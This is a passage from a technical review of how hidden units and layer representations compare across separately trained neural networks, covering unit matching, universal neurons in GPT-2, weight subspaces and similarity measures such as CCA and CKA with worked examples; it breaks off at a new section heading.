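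The spiral networks needed 12 to 16 hidden units, and six components captured 97.9% of the variance. The largest, with 40.7%, followed x. The second and fourth, with 20.7% and 9.8%, together distinguished the spirals. A straight line through a plot of these two components put 172 of the 194 points on the correct side. The network classified all 194 correctly, so some of the information must lie in the other components.

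Shultz and colleagues compared these results with the earlier analyses of the same tasks:

| Task | Scaled, correlation | Unscaled, correlation | Unscaled, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Quadrants separate, but no component has a clear role | x and y first, then the answer | The answer first, then x and y |
| Addition and multiplication | Three components jointly separate answers and operations | Inputs dominate and no component isolates "equal" | The answer, then the operation, then the digits |
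| Spirals | No separation | No separation | Two components together separate most points |

The covariance matrix gives the clearest picture in each case. This is good evidence that the matrix is the better tool for interpreting a single network, but it doesn't show whether different runs agree.

### How much of the agreement comes from the task

Shultz and colleagues conclude that their results are "sufficiently abstract to characterize different nets learning the same problem". The three networks trained on each task seemed to have the same kinds of component, but the inputs and labels alone would produce much of this agreement.

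The direct connections are one reason. An input's contribution is its value times a fixed weight, so its column in the table is a scaled copy of the input. In the arithmetic task, one input is 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication. Its contribution is therefore 0 for every addition problem and a constant for every multiplication problem. The component that separates the operations was strongly associated with this input, so the separation doesn't show that the hidden units learned to represent the operation.

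The labels have a similar effect. The contributions to an output add up to its logit, apart from the bias, so in every network that has learned the task, summing them gives a direction that separates the answers. With one output and n contributions, the variance of the first component before rotation must be at least 1/n of the logit's variance. That component doesn't have to follow the answer, though, and for the spirals it followed x.

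In the XOR task, these two effects are enough to predict the list of components. On a balanced grid, x, y and the answer are uncorrelated, so a table with just those three columns, suitably scaled, would give one component for each. Training could still have affected how much of the variance each component accounts for, but Shultz and colleagues report those shares for only one network.

It is less clear that the task determines how few components are needed. The XOR network with six hidden units has eight contributions, counting the two inputs, and three components captured nearly all of their variance. Learning may have caused this, or sigmoid units with two inputs may usually behave this way, since a sigmoid is nearly linear unless its input is large. Without the same figure for an untrained network, we can't tell which.

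Three networks are also very few. If only 40% of runs had a given structure, all three would still have it about 6% of the time. Shultz and colleagues judged the agreement from plots and reported no measure of it. They could easily have computed one for the XOR networks, which all received the same 100 patterns, by correlating the networks' 100 scores on each component.

Even a perfect correlation between contributions would not show that the output weights agree, because each contribution is a weight multiplied by an activation. The runs differed in the signs and sizes of their weights, and Shultz and Elman found that the loadings differed too. The networks arrange the input patterns similarly across runs once the activations are multiplied by the output weights.

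The weights on the direct connections would have been a fairer test of whether output weights agree, because they can be compared across runs without pairing hidden units. Neither paper makes this comparison. Here too, some agreement would follow from the task. To compare a + b with c, a network has to compute something close to a + b − c. In any successful addition network, the weights from a and b to the "greater" output are therefore likely to be roughly equal, and the weight from c is likely to be about the same size with the opposite sign.

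### Controls that would separate the two

One control would omit the direct connections and subtract from each remaining contribution the part that a linear function of the inputs and label can predict. If the remainders still gave similar scores across runs, the similarity could not come from simple copies of the inputs or labels.

The agreement between the trained networks could still come from the general shape of sigmoid units. To test this, one could give the hidden units random incoming weights, train only the output weights, and run the same analysis. The fully trained networks would have to agree more than these networks do to rule out this explanation.

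Shuffling the labels would test how much they contribute to the agreement between networks. Several networks would learn the same inputs, some with the same shuffled labels and some with different ones. Agreement between networks with different labels would measure how much the inputs contribute, while agreement between those with the same labels would show how much comes from fitting any set of labels, even a random one. The test is only practical if the networks can learn random labels, but cascade-correlation can keep adding hidden units until they do.

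Neither Shultz and Elman nor Shultz and colleagues report any of these controls. Bullinaria used random groups in the same period, but to test discriminant directions in a single network.

### Contributions in larger networks

The small size of these networks limits how far the results carry over to larger ones. Bullinaria describes comparing each contribution with the total input to its output. If a contribution is larger than the total, removing it reverses the sign of the total and usually changes the answer. In a simple model, every pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the network had as few hidden units as possible, and no pattern did when it had more than about 150. Networks with 5 to 16 hidden units may therefore rely on single contributions in a way that large ones do not.

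Shultz and Elman suggested testing their interpretations by removing units. If a hidden unit has a high loading on a component, removing it should damage whatever that component does. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Most of the layers they studied do not feed the outputs directly, so they estimated contributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to a unit along a path from a baseline. For each of 50,000 images, they summed the results over image positions to get one number per channel (a set of units that detect the same feature at different places).

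They used a sparse autoencoder instead of PCA. This is a small network that rebuilds each image's contributions from a few recurring patterns, or modes. For the class "black widow", they removed 2% of the channels, choosing ones with large weights in the two modes that best matched the class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Across the 1,000 classes, modes from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes from activations. Removing channels gives stronger evidence than a plot of scores because it tests whether the network depends on what the analysis found.

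The modes also matched the classes better than modes from activations did, particularly in intermediate layers, although the autoencoder never received the labels. Part of this match may come from the method, because Melander and colleagues measured contributions to the logit of the class the network ranked highest, which makes the calculation depend on the predicted class. At the last hidden layer, for instance, the calculation multiplies the activations by that class's row of W. Sanger's use of the target sign similarly brought the correct answer into the table.

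The modes were nearly identical when the autoencoder's random seed changed. All the contributions came from one trained ResNet-50, so the result shows that the decomposition is stable, but a second training run of the classifier could still give different modes.

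## Matching hidden units between image classifiers

The networks described so far offer little direct evidence that hidden units differ from run to run. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found no matching units across their NETtalk networks, but gave no figures. Because the numbering of units is arbitrary, a proper test has to search for the best pairing of units between two networks and measure how well the paired units match.

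In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched hidden units between image classifiers. They trained four networks from different random starts on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks followed the design of AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly.

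### Pairing units by correlation

Li and colleagues treated each channel of a convolutional layer as one unit. They recorded each unit's activations over the validation images and correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. Correlation does not depend on scale, so rescaling a ReLU unit does not change its correlations.

They then paired the units in two ways. Greedy matching pairs each unit with its most correlated unit in the other network, even if that unit is already paired. One-to-one matching uses every unit once and maximises the sum of the correlations. Suppose unit A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two units in the other network, and unit B has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the same two. Greedy matching pairs both A and B with the first unit. One-to-one matching pairs A with the second unit and B with the first, because 0.8 + 0.7 is more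 than 0.9 + 0.1.

The two methods usually gave a unit the same partner, but when they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may have different numbers of units for the same feature. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

| Layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error when predicting from all units |
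|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.44 |

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a unit with that correlation accounts for only a quarter of its partner's variance, but most units in the last three layers don't reach it. The use of correlation probably doesn't explain this. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

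### Predicting a unit from several others

A unit without a partner may still be a mixture of units in the other network. Li and colleagues therefore predicted each unit as a weighted sum of all the units in the other network's corresponding layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The last column of the table gives the lowest error over six penalty strengths. Under the strongest penalties, the error in every layer was close to 0.5, which is roughly the error from ignoring the other network.

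In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted each unit fairly well, with an error of 0.24. In the second layer, 2.5 units on average did almost as well as all 256, but both predictions left about three quarters of the variance unexplained. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the fitting had failed. A mild penalty lowered the error in all five layers, which suggests a problem with the fitting. A penalty can't improve a fully trained fit on its own training data, so the unpenalised fits were either unfinished or overfitted.

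They also clustered the units of two networks by these prediction weights. In the first layer, most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network. Some larger clusters contained four from each, and their units responded to similar image patches. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share small subspaces but use different directions within them. The evidence comes mainly from the first two layers and doesn't extend to the layer that feeds the outputs.

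### Groups of units that span the same space

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) defined the idea of a shared subspace exactly in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They represent each unit as a vector of its activations over a fixed set of inputs. A group of units spans the space of all weighted sums of their vectors. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so two groups that span the same space can supply it with the same information.

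Two groups X and Y match exactly if they span the same space. They match approximately, with tolerance ε, if the distance from each unit in X to the space spanned by Y is at most ε times the unit's length, and vice versa. With ε = 0.5, for example, each group must account for at least 75% of the squared length of every unit in the other.

The union of two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest match. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the units in both networks and removes any unit that lies too far from the space spanned by the other network's remaining units, repeating until there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of units that remain. Wang and colleagues also look for simple matches, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones, and prove that every match is a union of simple matches.

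Suppose one network has units with activations p, q and r, and another has p + q, p − q and s, where p, q, r and s are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The algorithm removes r and s. The other four units form an exact match, so the similarity is 4/6. This match is also simple, because neither p nor q exactly matches any single unit in the other network, and each correlates at only 0.71 with p + q.

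Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several designs, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Similarity between the networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was high in some layers near the output, which they attributed to the labels, reasoning that two accurate networks must have similar outputs and so must also be similar in the layers just before. Even in those layers, they found very few small matches.

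The scores are near zero partly because the test is strict. A unit that the other network predicts almost well enough counts as completely unmatched, and removing it can push other units below the threshold. Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks really differ this much or the measure is wrong.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) makes a looser comparison, using the feature vectors of CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds. The average correlation between dimensions with the same number was 0.005, and it rose to 0.902 when a rotation was fitted first. Arbitrary numbering could explain the low figure by itself, so these results don't show how well simply reordering the dimensions would have worked. The higher figure does show that two networks' layers can agree closely when each is compared as a whole. Other measures exist for that kind of agreement.

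### Rotations, width and untrained networks

If only the space spanned by a layer mattered, any rotation of its units would work equally well. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Despite the retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, and more so in deeper layers.

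The directions of individual units matter, but different runs don't necessarily find the same ones. Brown and colleagues found that the average correlation after the best one-to-one matching stayed almost constant as they widened the networks to as much as 32 times the original width.

This result was unexpected because wide networks had seemed nearly the same apart from the order of their units. Earlier researchers had reordered one network's units to match another's, averaged the two networks' weights and measured how much accuracy the average lost. They found that it lost less when the networks were wider. Brown and colleagues found that this also happens without any reordering, and even when they average a trained network with a random one. Wide networks tolerate noise in their weights better, so a successful average is weak evidence that their units correspond.

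At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks also matched each other better than two trained ones did, so by this measure training usually makes individual units less alike. Some of the correlation between matched units must therefore come from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

Other researchers find that units match better than chance, but they define chance differently. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lets a unit split its match among several partners, and tracks the score as one network's activations are gradually rotated. It concludes that the original axes are not arbitrary, even between different architectures or networks trained on different data. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that later large-scale comparisons also found unit matching meaningfully above chance. The two kinds of result are compatible because a rotated baseline tests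 whether units are special directions in the layer, while an untrained baseline tests whether training made them agree.

Brown and colleagues also found a way to make units match more closely between runs. They trained one network, copied its early layers into a second, froze those layers and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks of layers considerably raised the correlation between matched units in the later layers. Much of the variation between runs may therefore begin in the early layers and pass on to the rest.

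### Mixed features

Units can also fail to match when two networks have learned the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, study superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so each unit responds to several. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its partner mixes n uncorrelated features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If one network pairs features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while another pairs them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, matched units share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

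Researchers trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units to reconstruct 64 known features. Almost every unit's best match in the other network scored below 0.5, even when they considered only features that both networks had learned. They then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features mixed together in the units, and matched those features instead of the units. The scores rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units but fell for those with 8, where the two networks had learned fewer features in common.

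In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, matching features instead of units improved the scores in both layers tested in a transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet-50, but lowered them in an intermediate layer of ResNet-50. Superposition may therefore explain some poor matches, but the true features of these classifiers are unknown. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder might be constructing new features instead of recovering existing ones.

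### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, comparing five training runs of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. They recorded the activations of hidden units ("neurons") over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one run, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other network's layers. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the four runs, was above 0.5.

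Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium, a little over 1%, counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small. Many universal neurons had a clear meaning. For 18 of the 26 letters, for example, a neuron responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) analysed five GPT2-small runs three quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.3% of neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The share had grown slightly during training, and over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

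Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of these neurons, which would be very surprising. The result needs to be replicated before anyone can rely on it much.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a regularity in neurons' output effects that can be seen without matching neurons across runs. They multiplied each neuron's outgoing weights by the unembedding (the model's readout) to approximate the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. Some neurons promote a set of related tokens, such as years, and others suppress such a set. In all five GPT2-medium runs, promoting neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppressing neurons predominated at the very end. This pattern might have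 arisen because GPT-2 uses the same weights to read tokens in and to score them at the output, but five models from another family, Pythia, showed largely the same pattern. The overall distribution of output effects can therefore recur across runs even though few individual neurons do.

### Shared subspaces of weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that when networks share an architecture, each layer's weights tend to end up in the same low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of the starting weights or training data. To find this subspace, they stack the weights of many models, subtract the average and apply a form of PCA. They then rebuild each model from the leading directions and test how well it works.

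Kaushik and colleagues extracted a subspace with 16 directions per layer from about 500 vision transformers. Five other models rebuilt from these directions averaged 87.8% accuracy, down from 91.3%. About 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B also needed 16 or fewer directions. An adapter is a small set of changes to a pretrained model's weights, so these 500 all share a starting point and are not independent runs. Many of the vision transformers probably also descend from a few common checkpoints, since the team took them from a public repository without filtering.

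The nine ResNet-50 networks are a better test because each started from random weights and trained on a different dataset. Kaushik and colleagues left out five of the networks, one at a time, and reconstructed each from the subspace built from the other eight. When they kept the directions that account for 80% of the variance, the reconstructed networks had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. With 60% of the variance, accuracy fell to 56.7%.

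The shared directions show only a limited similarity between these networks. In a convolutional layer, each pair of input and output channels has its own small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. Kaushik and colleagues treat each grid as a separate point, so the shared directions describe patterns within a grid of nine numbers, not which channels connect to which. Each network keeps its own coefficients for every pair of channels, so two networks could share the directions perfectly without having a single hidden unit in common. In addition, about two thirds of the convolutional layers in a standard ResNet-50 have 1 × 1 grids. A single number can't be compressed further, so the method should reproduce these layers exactly, whatever the networks have learned.

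The paper also gives a condition under which two networks, trained on separate samples from the same data distribution, would have similar weight subspaces. Its main assumption is that training aligns each layer's dominant weight directions with the k directions along which the layer's inputs vary most. Let d be the distance between the two networks' subspaces at a layer, which is 0 if they coincide and at most 1. Then, with high probability,

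d at layer ℓ ≤ (2/δ) × (2ε + L × d at layer ℓ − 1).

Here ε is the error from estimating the inputs' covariance with limited data, and δ is the gap in variance between the k chosen directions and the next one. L limits how much a difference between subspaces at one layer can change the covariance of the inputs to the next. At the first layer, the bound is 4ε/δ. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the bounds for the first three layers are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.12, and they never exceed 0.14 at any layer. If L is 0.5 instead, the first three are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.56. The fourth is above 1, which is too large to be informative.

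Kaushik and colleagues have not proved the main assumption for general nonlinear networks, and they call this an open problem. Results for simpler systems, such as linear networks, make the assumption plausible. Kaushik and colleagues also state that their theory does not prove universality for the networks they studied.

The assumption about L is also a problem, because it depends on how the hidden units are numbered. If two networks are identical except that the first hidden layer of one has been reordered, their first-layer subspaces still coincide, so the assumption requires the next layer's inputs to have the same covariance matrix in both. Reordering the units generally changes that matrix, and then no value of L satisfies the assumption. Beyond the first layer, the theorem therefore applies only to networks whose units already correspond, either because they share a starting point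 or because someone has aligned them, so it can't explain agreement between independently numbered units.

### Unmatched units and the readout

"Hidden units vary" is accurate if it means that most individual units in these networks have no close partner in another run. It does not mean that the layers carry different information, or that any direction in the layer would do as well as the units' own. The networks can also still compute the same outputs, because two readouts with different weights can give the same logits, as in the earlier example with a rotated hidden layer.

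Comparing individual output weights across runs makes sense only where hidden units have close matches, and the matching method can itself create agreement between them. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights together, then reorders the units to bring these descriptions as close as possible to an average over all the runs. This is a reasonable way to align whole networks, but it favours pairs with similar output weights, which biases any later test of whether those weights agree.

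Matching hidden units by their output weights can make the weights correlate even when they are unrelated. For example, suppose two networks each have 100 hidden units and one output, with output weights drawn at random. Matching the units by output weight alone amounts to sorting both lists of weights, and the sorted lists correlate almost perfectly. To avoid this, researchers can match units by activations alone on one set of images, keep only the pairs whose activations also correlate on a second set, and then compare their output weights.

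## Comparing whole layers with similarity measures

Since most hidden units have no close partner in another run, researchers also compare whole layers. They feed the same inputs to two networks, record one layer's activations in each, and calculate a score that does not depend on how the units are numbered. The common scores differ in which other changes to a layer leave the score unchanged. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders several scores by the mapping they allow between the two layers, from reordering the units, to rotations, to looser linear maps.

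### The measures and their formulas

Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted from its entries. Let Y be the corresponding table for the other network. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, which lie between 0 and 1. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer does not change this score.

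This average counts every direction equally, including those along which the activations barely vary. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore first applies PCA to each layer, keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) keeps all the directions but uses a weighted average, Σ αᵢρᵢ. The weight αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ lists the value of the i-th weighted sum on each input, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ lists the activations of unit j in the first network. Swapping the two networks or rotating the first network's layer can change the result of this version, called projection-weighted CCA.

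Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. The linear version measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their activations, and the whole comparison reduces to

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it, but stretching them more in some directions than in others usually does.

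The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation of one layer onto the other. If X and Y are first scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is 0 for layers that differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling, and 2 for layers with no linear relation.

Neighbour overlap uses only the nearest inputs. For each input, one lists the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, then divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The average of this ratio over all inputs is the Jaccard similarity. Any change to the activations that leaves the lists the same, even a nonlinear one, does not affect the score. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid that computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both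 networks.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have two hidden units and receive four inputs.

| Input | A | B | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

B's layer is A's layer with the first unit doubled and the second halved, the same stretch as in the earlier three-class example. When each network's readout matches its layer, the two networks give identical logits.

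To compute CKA, take inner products between the centred columns. A's first column with itself gives 4 and its second gives 16. For B, these are 16 and 4. The first columns of A and B have an inner product of 8, as do the second columns, and all the remaining inner products are 0. So

CKA = (8² + 8²) / (√(4² + 16²) × √(16² + 4²)) = 128 / 272 ≈ 0.47.

| Measure | Result for A and B | Result for identical layers |
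|---|---|---|
| CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 3 in A but input 2 in B, and the nearest neighbours of the other inputs also differ. If we compare each input's two nearest neighbours instead, the lists agree completely. The measures therefore range from perfect agreement to none for two layers that support exactly the same outputs.

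CKA differs from CCA mainly in how much weight it gives to variance. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal directions of the two layers, written as unit-length lists of values over the inputs, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances along them. Kornblith and colleagues show that the average squared canonical correlation is the sum of all the ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² divided by the number of units in the smaller layer, while

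CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²).

If a shared direction has a tenth of the variance of another in both networks, it contributes a hundredth as much to CKA.

They also prove that CCA becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. An invertible linear map can then generally turn any set of activations into any other, so a score that these maps don't change will be the same whatever the network has learned. Bullinaria had the same problem with 160 words in 300 dimensions.

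CKA still varies in that situation, but it is biased upwards. Two layers of p units with unrelated random activations on n inputs have a CKA of roughly p/(n + p), so 9,000 units and 1,000 inputs give about 0.9. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions, and notes that debiased versions of CKA correct this only for CKA. The bias is smaller at the last hidden layer of an image classifier, which often has a few hundred units, as long as researchers use thousands of images.

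### Finding the same layer in another run

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They left out the logits, which left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on the 12 encoder sublayers of ten transformers trained to translate English into German, where guessing would succeed about 8% of the time.

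| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% | 94.9% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.3% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% | 89.5% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% | 90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 96.1% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% | 76.0% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% |
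| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, three widths | 80.6–99.3% | 70.5–93.6% |

The Gaussian kernel replaces the inner product of two inputs with a function of the distance between them. The transformer figures are for activations taken just after each sublayer's main operation, and they vary with where the activations are measured. Average CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places tested.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, CKA is clearly the best measure, and most versions of CCA do no better than guessing. The transformer results make it hard to treat this ranking as general. The test is also only relative, because a measure passes if the corresponding layer scores higher than the other eight, even if all nine scores are low. The 99.3% therefore does not measure how similar the layers are.

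Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set a harder test by also comparing each layer with the others in its own network. They used the language model BERT, trained from different seeds. Measured by projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of another run than from any other layer of its own network. Measured by CKA, it was closer to the other run's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network.

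### Clusters by learning rate

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the random initialization and the learning rate (the size of the steps training takes when changing the weights). They computed the CCA distance between the eighth layers of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy.

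The clusters almost perfectly matched groups that earlier research had found by removing units and recording how quickly accuracy fell. This makes it much more likely that they reflect a real difference between the networks, and not a flaw in projection-weighted CCA, which did badly at identifying layers. Agreement between runs therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data, and a result for runs that differ only in their seed may not hold when the learning rate also differs.

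Width also affects how similar layers are. In groups of five networks, Morcos and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar layers, and that CCA distance across pairs had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA approached 1 as layers grew wider, sooner in early layers than in later ones. Brown and colleagues saw almost no change in the correlation between matched units as they widened their networks, so the overall similarity of layers can increase with width even if their individual units don't match any better.

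### Similarity near the output and shared labels

Wang and colleagues attributed the high similarity near the output to the labels. An experiment by Morcos and colleagues partly tests this explanation. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with one shared set of random labels. Every network fitted its labels almost perfectly. The random-label networks are close to the shuffled-label control that Shultz's group lacked.

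In the early layers, networks were equally similar whether they were trained on true or random labels. In later layers, the true-label networks were much more similar to each other than the random-label networks were. The true-label networks were still some distance apart, but they grew more alike again over the final two layers. The random-label networks were no more similar to each other than to the true-label networks. At the softmax outputs, the networks in each group agreed almost exactly on the training images, but only the true-label networks agreed on test images.

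Outputs on training images agree even when the labels are random, so this agreement follows from shared labels. Shared labels alone do not seem to make the late hidden layers similar. But true labels are related to what the images show, so similar features are useful to every network that learns to predict them. The similarity between late hidden layers trained on true labels may therefore still come from the data.

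The labels must have some effect on the last hidden layer, because the logits are weighted sums of its activations. With ten classes, the logits depend on at most nine directions in that layer, apart from a shift that softmax ignores. An average over a layer of 512 units could easily miss agreement in nine directions. Kornblith and colleagues counted about ten shared dimensions in the 64-unit last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, close to the number the labels would produce.

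However, they also computed CKA separately on the images of each class, and the average similarity was about the same as for all the images together. Every image in a class has the same label, so something else must make the networks represent the differences between those images in similar ways. The cause could be as simple as some cats looking more like dogs than others do.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, but their later layers were not similar. Both groups differed much more from untrained networks than from each other. Training therefore matters for the agreement, but Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA was fairly high even among the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although the three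 networks' filters looked completely different.

### When a few inputs or directions dominate

Davari and colleagues proved that CKA can collapse when only a few activations change. Copy a layer's activations and move one subset of the inputs further and further in a fixed direction. The CKA between the original and the copy then approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √d.

ρ is the share of inputs that belong to S, the subset that does not move, m is the average activation vector of S, E‖x‖² is the average squared length over all inputs, and d is an effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². The theorem also covers the movement of a single input, because after centring it makes no difference which of the two groups moved. ρ is then the share made up by that input. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier that started at average length and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is about 0.001, even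 though the other 9,999 activations keep their positions relative to one another.

They then fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, using 10,000 training images, and it got about 91% of them right. When they moved a whole class's activations in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries, CKA between the original and moved versions fell to almost 0, but the same classifier still got over 90% right on both. The classifier was a probe rather than the network's own readout, but the same argument applies to the readout whenever the movement is perpendicular to its weights.

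Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between their layers, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with almost no loss of accuracy. Making all the layers of one network look similar lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%. Ordinary training does not aim for such patterns, and Davari and colleagues accept that the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. But they cite a case that arose naturally, in which earlier researchers traced a striking similarity between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images.

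Noise can also lower CKA between layers that contain the same signal. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when one of the layers also has strong noise spread over many units, CKA is at most of the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions of the signal and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

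### The readout is missing from the formulas

None of these measures uses W, so replacing both readouts with random numbers would not change any score at the last hidden layer.

Low scores can therefore come from directions that do not affect the output. If network A from the worked example gains a third unit with activations 8, 0, 0 and 8 and zero weight to every class, the logits do not change, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.25.

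Two layers can have a high similarity score even if they differ in the direction that determines the output. Suppose the first unit in each of two networks has centred activations 3, 3, −3 and −3, but each readout uses only the second unit to decide between two classes. The second unit's activations are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in one network and 1, −1, −1 and 1 in the other.

CKA = 36² / (36² + 4²) ≈ 0.99,

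but the networks disagree on inputs 3 and 4. Average CCA gives 0.5, because it counts both directions equally.

One reply is that the measures do compare readouts, though not the trained ones. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many of them can be rewritten as comparisons of optimal linear readouts. CKA illustrates the idea with a cruder readout. If z is a list of random target values, one for each input, the two layers can be given the readout weights Xᵀz and Yᵀz. The inner product of the two readouts' outputs, averaged over many draws of z, is proportional to the numerator of CKA. A high score thus means that the layers would tend to support similar answers across arbitrary tasks. But a classifier's readout serves one task, which may depend on directions that contribute little to that average.

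### Tests against behaviour

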